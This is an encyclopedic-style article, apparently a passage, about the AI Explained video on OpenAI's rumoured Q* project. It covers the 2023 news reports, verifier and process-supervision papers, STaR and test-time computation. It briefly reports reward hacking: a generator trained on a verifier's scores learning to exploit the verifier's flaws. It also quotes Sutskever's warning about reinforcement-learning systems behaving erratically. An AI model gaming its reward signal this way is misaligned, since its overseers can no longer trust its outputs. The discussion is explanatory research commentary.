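# The AI Explained video "Q* – Clues to the Puzzle?" (2023)

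## The Q* reports and the channel that examined them

"Q* – Clues to the Puzzle?" is a 27-minute video that the YouTube channel AI Explained posted in late November 2023. Its maker, known publicly as Philip, wanted to work out what was behind press reports of a breakthrough at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. According to the reports, the breakthrough was called Q* (pronounced "Q star") and could solve math problems, but they mostly did not explain how it worked. Philip argued that much of the answer was already in OpenAI's published research on checking a model's reasoning step by step and on using more computation while the model answers.

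Many people guessed about Q* that week. Philip's guess is worth revisiting three years later because it named specific papers, people and methods, and a good part of it can now be checked. In July 2024 Reuters described an OpenAI reasoning project called Strawberry, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) identified as the current version of Q*. Two months later OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model.

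### The firing and the return

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and according to Android Authority it did not elaborate even to the interim chief executives who followed. The Information reported that an internal memo the next morning attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communication" rather than "malfeasance". More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to quit. On 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle to bring Altman back and reorganize the board, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board's ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) recounts.

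For five days almost nobody outside the company knew why any of this had happened, and people speculated. By Monday 20 November the magazine Fast Company had run a story on the theory that OpenAI had secretly come close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at most work. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* pointed out that the story's only source was speculation on the social network X. Two days later, two established news outlets published reports that seemed to confirm the theory.

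### What Reuters and The Information reported

Both articles appeared on the night of Wednesday 22 November. Later retellings tend to blend them, but they made different claims on different evidence.

Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that several staff researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances, which included worries about commercializing advances before understanding their consequences. They did not specify which dangers the letter described. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who wrote it did not respond to requests for comment.

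Reuters had less support for its claims about Q* itself. One anonymous person told the agency that the new model, given vast computing resources, could solve certain math problems. The person said it performed only at the level of grade-school students, but that acing such tests had made researchers very optimistic about its future. The article also cited one person as saying that some at OpenAI thought Q* might be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. Reuters could not verify these capabilities.

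Reuters also changed the text after publication. In the first wording, Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, told employees that a letter about Q* had "precipitated the board's actions". A forum post titled "Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs" preserves that version. A second early version dropped the claim that the letter caused the firing. In it, Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) wrote that Murati had mentioned the project and said that the board had received a letter. In the fuller text that Reuters published later, one source said that OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and the letter in an internal message.

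The fuller text also contains a paragraph, missing from the early version, that Philip's argument relies on. It describes an "AI scientist" team formed by combining two earlier groups, Code Gen and Math Gen. Multiple sources confirmed to Reuters that the team existed. One said it was exploring how to improve the reasoning of existing models and eventually have them do scientific work. Philip and SiliconANGLE both say that the letter to the board mentioned this team's work. Reuters wrote only that researchers had "flagged" the work, without saying where, and did not say that the team had built Q*.

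The Information, a subscription technology publication, gave more detail about the research. Its story described a technical advance that would let OpenAI build far more powerful models, and a model, Q*, that could solve math problems it had not seen before. The video quotes and paraphrases the article at length. It reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of the board that fired Altman, led the work behind the advance, and that two top researchers (Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, whom the video does not name) then built Q* on his method. According to the video, Sutskever had also run an earlier project, GPT-Zero, whose team suspected that language models might make new academic discoveries if they had more time and computing power to produce each response. Lukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language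 models, had a key role in that project. The techniques the team tried included "test-time computation", which means computation used while a model answers rather than during training.

The Information added that the advance had helped OpenAI get around a shortage of high-quality training data. According to its rough chronology, Sutskever came to have reservations about the technology, and in July 2023 he set up the "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. Marketing AI Institute noted in its summary of the article that a demonstration of the model had recently circulated.

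That chronology does not fit easily with a remark that many people took as a hint. On 16 November, the day before the firing, Altman spoke at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco about being in the room when OpenAI researchers "push the veil of ignorance back", most recently "in the last couple weeks". Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, suggested that Altman may have meant Q*. That is possible, but if the underlying advance came before July, he must have meant a later result or the demonstration, and the remark does not identify either.

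### What the denials covered

OpenAI responded the same night through its spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, who told The Verge that Murati had informed employees what the media reports were about but "did not comment on the accuracy of the information". The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI has caused a stir* (2023) presented this as a refutation, but Bolton disputed only that Murati had confirmed the story. Her statement leaves open whether Q* existed, what it could do and whether anyone wrote to the board.

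The Verge reported the stronger denial, from an unnamed source who said that the directors never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. This contradicts Reuters, which relied on two anonymous sources. Pixel Envy pointed out that the two sides disagreed only about the letter and its role, and that neither had shown that OpenAI had made an AGI breakthrough. Later reporting did not support the link between Q* and the firing.

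Philip opened the video by saying that OpenAI had denied that the letter precipitated the firing, which merges the company's narrow statement with the anonymous source's broad one. But it led him to caution, reasonably, that a lot else had been going on at OpenAI and that the dispute might not be just about an AI breakthrough. If the letter never existed, the case for what Q* was technically loses very little, since most of it comes from The Information's account and from published papers. The letter matters more to the video's side question of what might have frightened the researchers.

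Some people doubted the story from the start. The Information's follow-up called its article "a tad more circumspect" than the Reuters one. It also quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus, a regular critic of claims about AI. Marcus congratulated OpenAI on its breakthrough beneath a screenshot of an answer from Microsoft's Bing, which runs on OpenAI's models, denying that Australia exists.

### The channel

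AI Explained covers new models and research papers for a general audience. Philip describes it as "hype-free" in the listing for the *AI Explained Official Podcast*. The listing also credits Philip with Simple Bench, a test meant to show where language models still reason worse than people. Big Think, which has published Philip's essays, lists two ventures besides the channel, the newsletter Signal to Noise and a community called AI Insiders, which has more than 1,000 professionals who work with generative AI in 30 industries.

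Philip's usual method is to read technical papers in full and compare their details with public remarks by the people who wrote them. For this video, he followed names from the news reports to lists of authors, then to old posts on X and recorded talks by Kaiser that hardly anyone had watched. He had covered the central paper, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*, when it came out in the spring, and had speculated on 1 June about how much further its method might go with more computation, so his theory partly predated the Q* reports. Philip also spoke to insiders and tried the idea on a senior machine-learning researcher at a leading AI laboratory, who thought it was a real possibility. He names none of these people, so their support is hard to weigh.

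The video's tone is more restrained than most of what circulated that week. Philip begins by saying that the video offers clues and does not claim to solve the puzzle. He then corrects a popular clip in which Altman supposedly called the new system a "creature". In the full clip, Philip says, Altman was glad that people had come to see AI as part of the toolbox. Near the end, Philip admits that the theory might be completely wrong.

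The sponsor was AssemblyAI, a company that sells speech-to-text software. Philip says the channel approached the company. AssemblyAI's tools also powered a chatbot, promoted in the video's last minutes, that had access to the transcripts of the channel's videos. The company had no evident stake in what Q* turned out to be.

Choppity's *AI Explained Podcast*, an undated page from a company that sells video-editing software, gives the channel 550,000 YouTube subscribers. No dated subscriber count has turned up for 2023 or the present, nor has the video's view count or exact upload date. The video mentions OpenAI's denial and the "AI scientist" team, so Philip cannot have finished it before the night of 22 November. The channel was still active in 2026.

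### Why grade-school math was news

Pocket calculators had done arithmetic for decades by 2023, but a machine that did sums could still excite people at OpenAI because language models work quite differently. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it processes the number five as a token like any other.

Understanding AI's "The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project" uses a puzzle about apples to explain the difficulty. Susan gets five apples and then six more, eats three and gives three to Charlie. Bob takes the rest, eats one and gives half of what remains to Charlie. Charlie then gets seven apples from John, gives Susan two-thirds of the pile, and gets four back. How many does Charlie have?

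Every step is easy. Susan has 11 apples, then 8, then 5. Bob is left with 4 after eating one, and hands over 2. Charlie now has 3 + 2 + 7 = 12, keeps a third of them, which is 4, and ends with 8. A model has met "5 + 6 = 11" thousands of times in its training text, so it can produce that line reliably. It has almost certainly never met the whole calculation:

((5 + 6 − 3 − 3 − 1) / 2 + 3 + 7) / 3 + 4 = 8

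If the model has to give the answer at once, it has nowhere to keep the intermediate results, and because a mistake in any step is enough to make the answer wrong, it will often get it wrong.

In January 2022, Google researchers described a remedy called chain of thought, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps and uses them to work out the final answer. Each new line only has to follow from the lines above it, and each is likely to resemble something in the training data. The technique helps a great deal, but a model can still write a wrong line and continue as if it were correct.

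Researchers measured progress on such problems with two collections. OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems roughly like the apple problem. MATH is harder and draws on high-school competitions. In one of the talks the video plays, Kaiser says its makers designed it to show what models could not do. Reuters' source described Q* as working at grade-school level, which is the level of GSM8K and well below that of MATH.

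SiliconANGLE noted in November 2023 that systems already on the market could solve problems at that level, so solving them cannot by itself account for the excitement. The Information's phrase about problems the model "hadn't seen before" suggests that researchers thought it was working out answers rather than recalling them. But the phrase is loose, since any properly run test keeps its questions out of the training data. Neither outlet said how large the model was or what score it got, so an outsider could not tell whether the improvement was modest or startling.

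Math was also attractive because it suits reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this method to train programs that played Atari games and later AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaGo could play against itself endlessly because the rules of Go determine who won, so no person had to judge. Essays and advice can't be scored by such rules, but math problems come close because a computer can easily compare the final answer with the correct one. Checking the reasoning behind the answer is much harder to automate, and in May 2023 OpenAI was still paying people to do it.

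## The video's main argument: checked steps and longer computation

Those paid checkers read solutions line by line and marked each step right or wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper OpenAI published on 31 May 2023, used their marks, and the video treats it as the crux of the Q* story. Philip hypothesized that Q* was an improved version of the paper's method, run with much more computation when answering. He thought the combination would push the score on the MATH problems from 78% toward 100%.

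In this scheme, one language model, the generator, writes many candidate solutions. A second model, the verifier, grades each one step by step, and the system returns the solution with the best grade. This process doesn't change the generator. Philip considered retraining it only later in the video, while guessing what the name Q* meant.

### The clues

Philip reached this argument mostly by following names. He began with Code Gen and Math Gen, the two groups behind the "AI scientist" team. There was very little public information about either, but he found an old post in which Altman praised a "really exciting process supervision result" from Math Gen and linked to the paper. Process supervision means training a model on whether each step of its reasoning is right. The link to Math Gen is well supported, since Hunter Lightman, the paper's first author, also placed the work in that team in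 a July 2023 talk, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*.

The next clue was a September post by Noam Brown, who had joined OpenAI that summer after building programs that played poker and the board game Diplomacy. Brown was hiring engineers to work on multi-step reasoning, and he wrote that his team had recently reached 78% on MATH and that its new plans were "even more ambitious". Philip suggested that the more ambitious goal was to ace such tests, as Reuters had put it.

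That step in the argument mixes up two tests, since Reuters' source was talking about grade-school math. According to Lightman, GPT-4 was already solving about 92% of GSM8K, a grade-school math test, by July, and his team considered the test more or less solved. Acing it would have been less ambitious than the goal Brown was advertising.

Philip next turned to Ilya Sutskever, whom The Information credited with the underlying advance. *Let's Verify Step by Step* was the most recent research paper to list him as an author. The Information's rough chronology put the advance before July, which fits the paper's May publication. Philip also played a recording from a conference where someone asked Sutskever whether models would be able to state a new mathematical conjecture within five years. "Are you sure that the current model cannot do it?" Sutskever replied. The clip ends before he finishes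 his answer, and the part it includes is about GPT-4, which was already on sale.

The Information had also mentioned "test-time computation" and Łukasz Kaiser's part in the GPT-Zero project. Philip followed the phrase to a 2021 OpenAI paper that Kaiser co-wrote, and followed Kaiser's name to two recorded talks. He called the talks "arguably the strongest bit of evidence that I've got".

In the clips, Kaiser says that chain of thought gets around a transformer's fixed limit on how much it can compute for an input of a given length. He describes asking the model to number its steps and checking each one separately ("was step three correct?"). He says this raises the score on MATH to almost 80%, a gain he calls "insane." He expects chains of thought to be a big topic in the coming years. He also expects them to need training as well as prompting, and to help models generalize from less data.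 He thinks they might eventually include images, so that a model could work through what would happen next in the world.

The talks show that Kaiser, whom The Information connected with GPT-Zero, was enthusiastic about checking steps, but they are weaker evidence about an unreleased system. His "almost 80%" looks like the published 78%. He credits it simply to letting the model think, but the published result also required a specially trained verifier and up to 1,860 attempts per problem. Philip introduced one clip by saying that Kaiser calls the method a major focus for 2024, but Kaiser speaks only of the next few years.

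### Picking the best of many attempts

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) first trained GPT-3 models of several sizes on the GSM8K problems and plotted accuracy against size. If the trend continued, a model would need about 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to solve 80% of the test problems, some 57,000 times as many as the 175 billion in the largest GPT-3.

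"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" proposes checking solutions as a way to improve accuracy with fewer resources. The researchers first trained a generator on the 7,500 training problems, stopping early so that its solutions stayed varied. The generator then produced 100 solutions to each problem, and a program labeled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They used these labels to train a verifier to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. At test time, the generator produced 100 new solutions to each problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

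With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues described the gain as roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size, and Philip quoted the figure correctly. The small model takes less computation to train but more to run. If the computation per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters, writing 100 solutions and grading all of them takes about seven times as much computation as one answer from the large model.

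Philip said that taking a majority vote among the top-ranked solutions had a massive effect. In the paper, this vote is an optional addition to the verifier, and with 100 samples it works best when limited to the top three to five solutions.

He also left out a result that matters more for his theory. When Cobbe and colleagues had the 6-billion-parameter system choose from more and more solutions, accuracy rose until there were about 400 solutions, then fell. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that happen to score very well, which a longer search eventually turns up. Philip did mention a related flaw in the training data, where solutions were labeled good even if they reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

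### Grading every step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) addressed that flaw. GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems one line at a time, and people labeled each line positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. Lightman said in the July talk that the team ended up recruiting math and physics PhD students who wanted something like a teaching-assistant job with slightly better pay. To make each label more informative, the researchers mostly showed labelers solutions with wrong answers that the current verifier rated highly. The final training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

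A verifier trained this way is a process reward model. It estimates the probability that each step is right, and multiplying those probabilities gives a score for the whole solution, so a single bad step is enough to make the score low. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of about 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.10, the score falls to about 0.09.

For comparison, the researchers trained a verifier by outcome supervision, using only the final answers, as in 2021. On 500 held-out problems, the process reward model picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time. Lightman reported 72.4% for the outcome-trained verifier and 69.6% for taking GPT-4's most common answer. The process reward model did better at every number of samples, and its lead grew with more samples.

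Philip had noticed the widening gap on 1 June, and he imagined a future model sampling a trillion solutions. He put the difference at about 10%, which is closer to the lead over majority voting (8.6 points) than to the lead over the outcome-trained verifier (5.8 points). Only the 5.8-point lead measures what step labels add. A trillion samples would be more than 500 million times the largest number tried in the experiment.

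The two verifiers learned from different sets of solutions, so even the 5.8-point gap may not come entirely from the type of label. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on much smaller models, using their large process reward model in place of human labelers. This let them train every small verifier on the same solutions and change only the type of label. Verifiers trained on step labels still did clearly better at every amount of data. Part of the advantage came from no longer rewarding right answers reached by bad reasoning. The researchers attributed the rest to the extra information in step labels, which mark where a solution went wrong.

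An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found the two kinds of supervision about equally accurate on grade-school math. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between that result and their own mainly to the amount of data. The earlier result still fits poorly with the video's theory, because Reuters' source put Q*'s math at grade-school level.

The researchers also tested the methods on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, including Advanced Placement (AP) tests, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the AMC math competitions. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

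| Exam | Questions | Process-trained verifier | Outcome-trained verifier | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On all three AP exams, the outcome-trained verifier did worse than a simple majority vote, so using a poor verifier can be worse than using none. Philip said the method "somewhat generalized" to chemistry, physics and other subjects, which is fair if "other subjects" means calculus and more competition math. All of these subjects were tested with technical questions that have definite answers. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), calls it unknown how far the results extend beyond math.

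### More samples or a better checker

One of the paper's examples is to find the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. GPT-4 found the answer, −√3, in only one attempt out of 1,000, because the solution needs several trigonometric identities in an order that is hard to guess. The process reward model still picked out a correct solution. The researchers chose this example to show the method at its best, but it is useful for considering how much each half of Philip's hypothesis contributes.

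If a generator is right once in 1,000 tries on average and makes 1,000 tries, the chance that every try fails is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one right answer is about 63%. A majority vote would almost never find it. On average, the 1,000 tries contain one right solution and 999 wrong ones, so a verifier that passes every right solution and mistakenly passes 0.1% of the wrong ones would pass about one of each. A solution chosen at random from those that passed would then be right only about half the time.

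If *p* is the chance that an attempt is right, *f* the share of wrong attempts that pass, and *N* the number of attempts, then the chance that any one attempt passes is

q = p + (1 − p) × f

and a system that picks at random among the passing solutions gives the right answer with probability

(p / q) × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

The first factor depends only on the quality of the generator and the verifier. More attempts can improve only the second factor, which is the chance that at least one of them passes.

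| Wrong solutions that pass | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 61% | 91% |
| None | 63% | over 99.9% |

With the weaker verifier, ten times as much computation raises the success rate only from 43% to 50%, and further sampling never raises it above 50%. Making the verifier ten times stricter, with no extra sampling, raises the rate to 61%. Both changes together raise it to 91%. This is the best argument for Philip's combination of the two papers, because long computation helps little on hard problems unless the checking is very good.

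Unlike this one, real verifiers make mistakes that are not random, and the system picks the solution with the highest score, so a larger search can make results worse, as it did in 2021. Lightman and colleagues saw a slight decline of this kind in their outcome-trained verifier on the easiest problems, but not in their process reward model. The process reward model still missed some mistakes. In one probability problem, Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random one back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up as they started. GPT-4 overlooked that Bob has two balls of the matching color to choose from and answered 1/6 instead of 1/3, and the process reward model did not catch the error. GPT-4 solved this problem in 18.5% of attempts, so there were plenty of correct solutions, and the difficulty was recognizing them.

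Better checking was also expensive. In July Lightman called the cost of human labels a basic obstacle to scaling up and said that attempts to have GPT-4 grade steps instead were inconclusive. The untrained model often accepted obvious mathematical errors as correct. Later papers also report limits to automated checking. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing process reward models typically fail to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a generator trained directly on such a model's scores can learn to exploit its flaws without reasoning any better. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids step labels by rewarding a verifier only for judging the final outcome correctly, and finds that the verifier's checking of individual steps also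 improves.

### Hex and the price of an answer

For the other half of the hypothesis, Philip returned to research on board games. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex using AlphaZero, which learns from self-play, as AlphaGo did, and searches through possible continuations before each move. He then varied the length of that search at test time. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation let him cut test-time computation by a factor of about 15 without making the player weaker. Equivalently, a player with a tenth of the training computation could play as well by using about 15 times as much computation at test time.

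The result surprised Jones, who had expected computation at test time to help much more than computation in training. On reflection, he thought the two substitute for each other so easily because a search at test time has to improve play only in the current position, while training has to improve it in every position that might come up. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

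Philip thought that Kaiser and his co-authors had "probably" drawn on Jones's work in their 2021 paper. Nothing in the paper supports that. It does not cite Jones, and it credits the idea of sampling and ranking to other research on language models. Jones does thank Jacob Hilton, one of Kaiser's co-authors, and Jan Leike, who later co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but the acknowledgment shows only that they had advised Jones.

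The link to Brown is firmer because Brown himself cited Jones. In a series of posts in mid-2023, he wrote that he would try to make the search methods from games "truly general", and that success might one day bring language models 1,000 times better than GPT-4. He said answers might be 1,000 times slower and more expensive, but asked, in a line Understanding AI also quotes, "what inference cost would we pay for a new cancer drug?" His other example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open.

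The economics of longer computation are reasonable. A company pays for training once but pays for test-time computation on every question, so a 1,000-fold increase in cost per question would make a chatbot too expensive to run but would be trivial for a single answer worth millions. This assumes that someone can recognize the valuable answer. A proof can be checked line by line, but a candidate drug needs years of trials, which more sampling can't shorten.

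Brown also thought longer computation could help with safety, because a laboratory could spend $1 million computing one model's answers to preview what a more capable future model might do. Philip wondered whether OpenAI had done this, and whether Altman was referring to the result when he spoke of pushing back the "veil of ignorance". He had no evidence for this beyond the resemblance between Brown's idea and Altman's remark.

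### How far the clues reach

Philip wrongly said that Kaiser was a co-author of both OpenAI papers. Kaiser is an author of the 2021 paper, but Lightman and colleagues only thank him, along with eight others, for feedback and discussions. The mistake matters little, because Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and John Schulman worked on both papers, and the second explicitly builds on the first.

Sutskever's name is weaker evidence than the video suggests, because *Let's Verify Step by Step* does not mark him as one of its four primary authors. The Information credited Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with building Q*, but neither is an author of either paper or appears in the acknowledgments, which is a bigger problem for the video's argument. Philip followed the names that led him to *Let's Verify Step by Step* but did not look into Pachocki or Sidor.

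The dates are also of limited help. If the advance that gave Sutskever reservations was the method in the May paper, then OpenAI had already described it publicly and released the 800,000 labels, which would be odd if the discovery was alarming. If the advance was a better method, we can infer little from the paper's date about when it happened. Understanding AI, which started from the same two papers, reasoned that any breakthrough in automatic checking had to be more recent than the May paper.

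The Information's claim that the advance eased a shortage of training data also fits Philip's argument poorly, because the method in the paper needed a large new supply of expensive human data. Philip took the claim to mean that OpenAI had learned to use its existing data more efficiently, and he cited Kaiser's remark about generalizing from less data as support.

The clues do establish that in 2023 OpenAI had a group working on checked, multi-step reasoning, that it had a strong published result, and that it was hiring to go further. Brown and Lightman both went on to work on o1, according to the title of Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Kaiser described the origins of that line of work in *Learning Powerful Models* (2025), a talk for OpenAI's online forum. He recalled a GSM8K scaling curve from the period between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5,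 which implied that reaching even 60% would take a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters. He said this led the team to look for another way to make models more powerful. His account closely matches the problem that opens the 2021 paper, so that paper is the better supported of Philip's two sources for Q*.

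## The video's guesses about the name, and rival explanations

Philip's theory did not explain the name. About 18 minutes into the video, he says he tried every link he could find between Q* and *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and that the name is "still an open question". He calls his guesses about the star "much more speculative and tenuous" than what came before. But they include the possibility, missing from his main argument, that OpenAI was also retraining the generator.

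### The letter Q

The senior researcher who thought Philip's theory plausible suggested that the name might be generic. In reinforcement learning, a Q function gives the total reward to expect from taking an action *a* in a situation *s*. Q* is the version in which every later choice is the best one, and it obeys a recursive equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ × max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the situation the action leads to, and the maximum is over every action *a′* available there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and E averages over chance outcomes. Anyone who knows Q* can act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value.

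Q-learning, Philip's other candidate, learns these values by trial and error. The program starts with arbitrary guesses, and after each action it moves its guess for that action part of the way toward the right-hand side of the equation. Suppose it values an action at 0.2, takes it, receives no immediate reward, and reaches a state whose best action it values at 0.6. With no discounting and a step size of one half, the new guess is 0.4. DeepMind's Atari programs learned this way, with a neural network storing the guesses.

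In a math problem, the situation can be the problem plus the steps written so far, and the action can be the next step. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The technical note *llm rl variance* uses smaller steps, where each token can count as an action, and describes a single pass-or-fail reward at the end as common.

Philip compared choosing a reasoning step in *Let's Verify Step by Step* to choosing an action. The comparison is loose, because a process reward model estimates whether a step is correct, not the chance of success after it. A seating puzzle in Understanding AI illustrates the difference. Fifteen guests must fill five tables of three, and several refuse to sit together. GPT-4 filled three tables and got stuck, because Henry, Louise and Margaret all had to sit apart and only two tables were left. The article says that no specific step was a mistake,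 but GPT-4 had put Grant with Ingrid, against his wishes. If Kimmie took Ingrid's place, the third table would break no rule, so a good step checker should approve it, even though the remaining guests still couldn't be seated. If the model can't go back, Q* for that step is 0, while Q* for seating Henry, Grant and Jason there is 1, because the remaining guests can then be seated.

A language model can usually go back by writing that an approach has failed and starting again. With enough room to write, a perfect reasoner could therefore reach the right answer after almost any step, even a wrong one. Q* would then be 1 for nearly every step, making it useless for choosing between them. The chance that this particular model will go on to succeed is more useful in practice.

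Lightman and colleagues collected some information about progress by having labelers mark a correct step positive if it moved toward the solution and neutral if it did not. But the scoring method that worked best discarded this distinction by counting neutral steps as positive. In an early phase of the labeling, solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made almost no progress.

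Of Philip's two papers, the older one, from 2021, fits the letter Q better than the one he called the crux, because its verifier is closer to a Q function. Cobbe and colleagues trained the verifier, using only final answers, to predict after every token whether the solution would end in the right answer. They wrote that this "can be viewed as a token-level value function". A value function rates situations, while a Q function rates actions, but adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so rating the new text is equivalent to rating the choice of token. This verifier learned more slowly than one that judged only finished solutions, but it ended up more accurate.

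Later researchers combined the two ideas. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a method called Math-Shepherd, which rates a step by having a model continue from it several times and checking how often it reaches the right answer. This rate estimates the model's chance of success from that step, and no human has to label the steps.

Philip also tried to connect Q-learning and process supervision mathematically. Q-learning maximizes a sum of rewards, and he suggested that process supervision does something equivalent by maximizing the probability that no step fails. This can be made to work by taking logarithms, which turns the product of the step scores into a sum. A step scored 0.99 then adds a penalty of about 0.01, and a step scored 0.10 adds about 2.3. But this reward penalizes doubtful steps without giving any credit for progress. The published system also only ranked finished solutions and did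 not learn which step to take next.

Lightman and colleagues called training the generator with reinforcement learning "a natural next step", but deliberately left it out of their work. Philip wondered whether OpenAI had since done it. This is the most useful clue in everything he says about the Q, and it doesn't depend on the name.

### The star

For the star, Philip borrowed a suggestion from Peter Liu of Google DeepMind. Liu said it sounded as if OpenAI had got good numbers on GSM8K, and speculated that the star came from STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had proposed a way for a model to learn from its own successful reasoning:

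1. Show the model a few worked examples, typically ten, and have it write out reasoning and an answer for each problem in a large set.
2. Keep the reasoning that led to a right answer.
3. For each problem it got wrong, give it the right answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. Keep any that does, but remove the hint, as if the model had managed alone.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept, and start again with the improved model.

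The third step exists because a model gets no training signal from problems it fails, so without hints it eventually stops solving new ones.

Philip quoted the paper's statement that STaR performed comparably to a model 30 times larger. That result comes from multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where you put your grapes just before checking out. A 6-billion-parameter model trained with STaR scored 72.5% on them, against 73.0% for GPT-3. On GSM8K, the test Liu had in mind, the STaR-trained model scored only 10.7%, up from 5.8% for the same model trained to answer directly. The 2021 verifier paper also gives a figure of 30, but only because both papers compared a 6-billion-parameter model with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

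Philip compared STaR to Let's Verify, asking, "Does that remind you of Let's Verify?" The methods are opposites in one respect, because STaR never checks the steps. It keeps any reasoning that ends in the right answer, and a model can guess the right answer to a five-choice question a fifth of the time. Lightman and colleagues cite STaR among their evidence that models trained on outcomes regularly reach right answers by wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied solutions produced more right answers with bad reasoning behind them, and that training on these hurt the model.

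The Q and the star don't fit together well either. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the model directly to make successful outputs more likely. They note that they trained no separate value function, so STaR has nothing that corresponds to Q.

Still, Liu's suggestion better explains how OpenAI could have got around a shortage of training data than Philip's main theory does. Philip had played down synthetic data, but *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes STaR's core idea as building a set of synthetic reasonings by sampling and checking them. Philip also did not mention that OpenAI had used a small part of this method in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The researchers had GPT-4 write solutions, kept those with right answers and trained the generator on them once, solely to teach it the line-by-line format.

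Choosing STaR also doesn't rule out verifiers. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists a variant, V-STaR, that trains a verifier on both correct and incorrect solutions. The guess also gained some support in 2024, when Reuters compared Strawberry with STaR.

### Problems without an answer key

Liu thought math suited this kind of self-improvement because its answers are easy to check. If models could also reliably evaluate their other work, he argued, self-improvement could extend well beyond math. Philip offered this as another possible reason for the researchers' alarm, then played a clip of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explaining why it would be hard.

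The clip comes from Karpathy's hour-long talk *Intro to Large Language Models*. Karpathy says AlphaGo first learned by imitating strong human players and surpassed them only in a second stage, by playing against itself. Language models in 2023 were still at the first stage, and he saw the lack of a simple reward for open-ended language as the main obstacle to the second. His reasoning supports Philip's caution about going beyond math. In a later post quoted by Simon Willison, Karpathy attributed the "dramatic strides" of coding models partly to rewards that a program can verify.

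In the next clip, Sutskever warned that reinforcement learning is creative and can find solutions "which we might not be able to understand at all". He was worried about systems that pursue goals in the real world over medium or long periods. He said simple approaches to controlling them would produce behavior that made "the antics of Sydney seem very modest", referring to the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The clip came from *Opening Remarks*, a talk introducing AI alignment to machine-learning researchers. Sutskever gave it in February 2023, three months before *Let's Verify Step by Step*, so it is evidence of his general concerns, not of a reaction to Q*. A system that solves written math problems is also quite different from the systems he described.

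Philip concluded that the development was probably a big step forward for narrow domains like mathematics, but "in no way yet a solution for AGI", because the world was still too complex for the method.

### What other people thought Q* was

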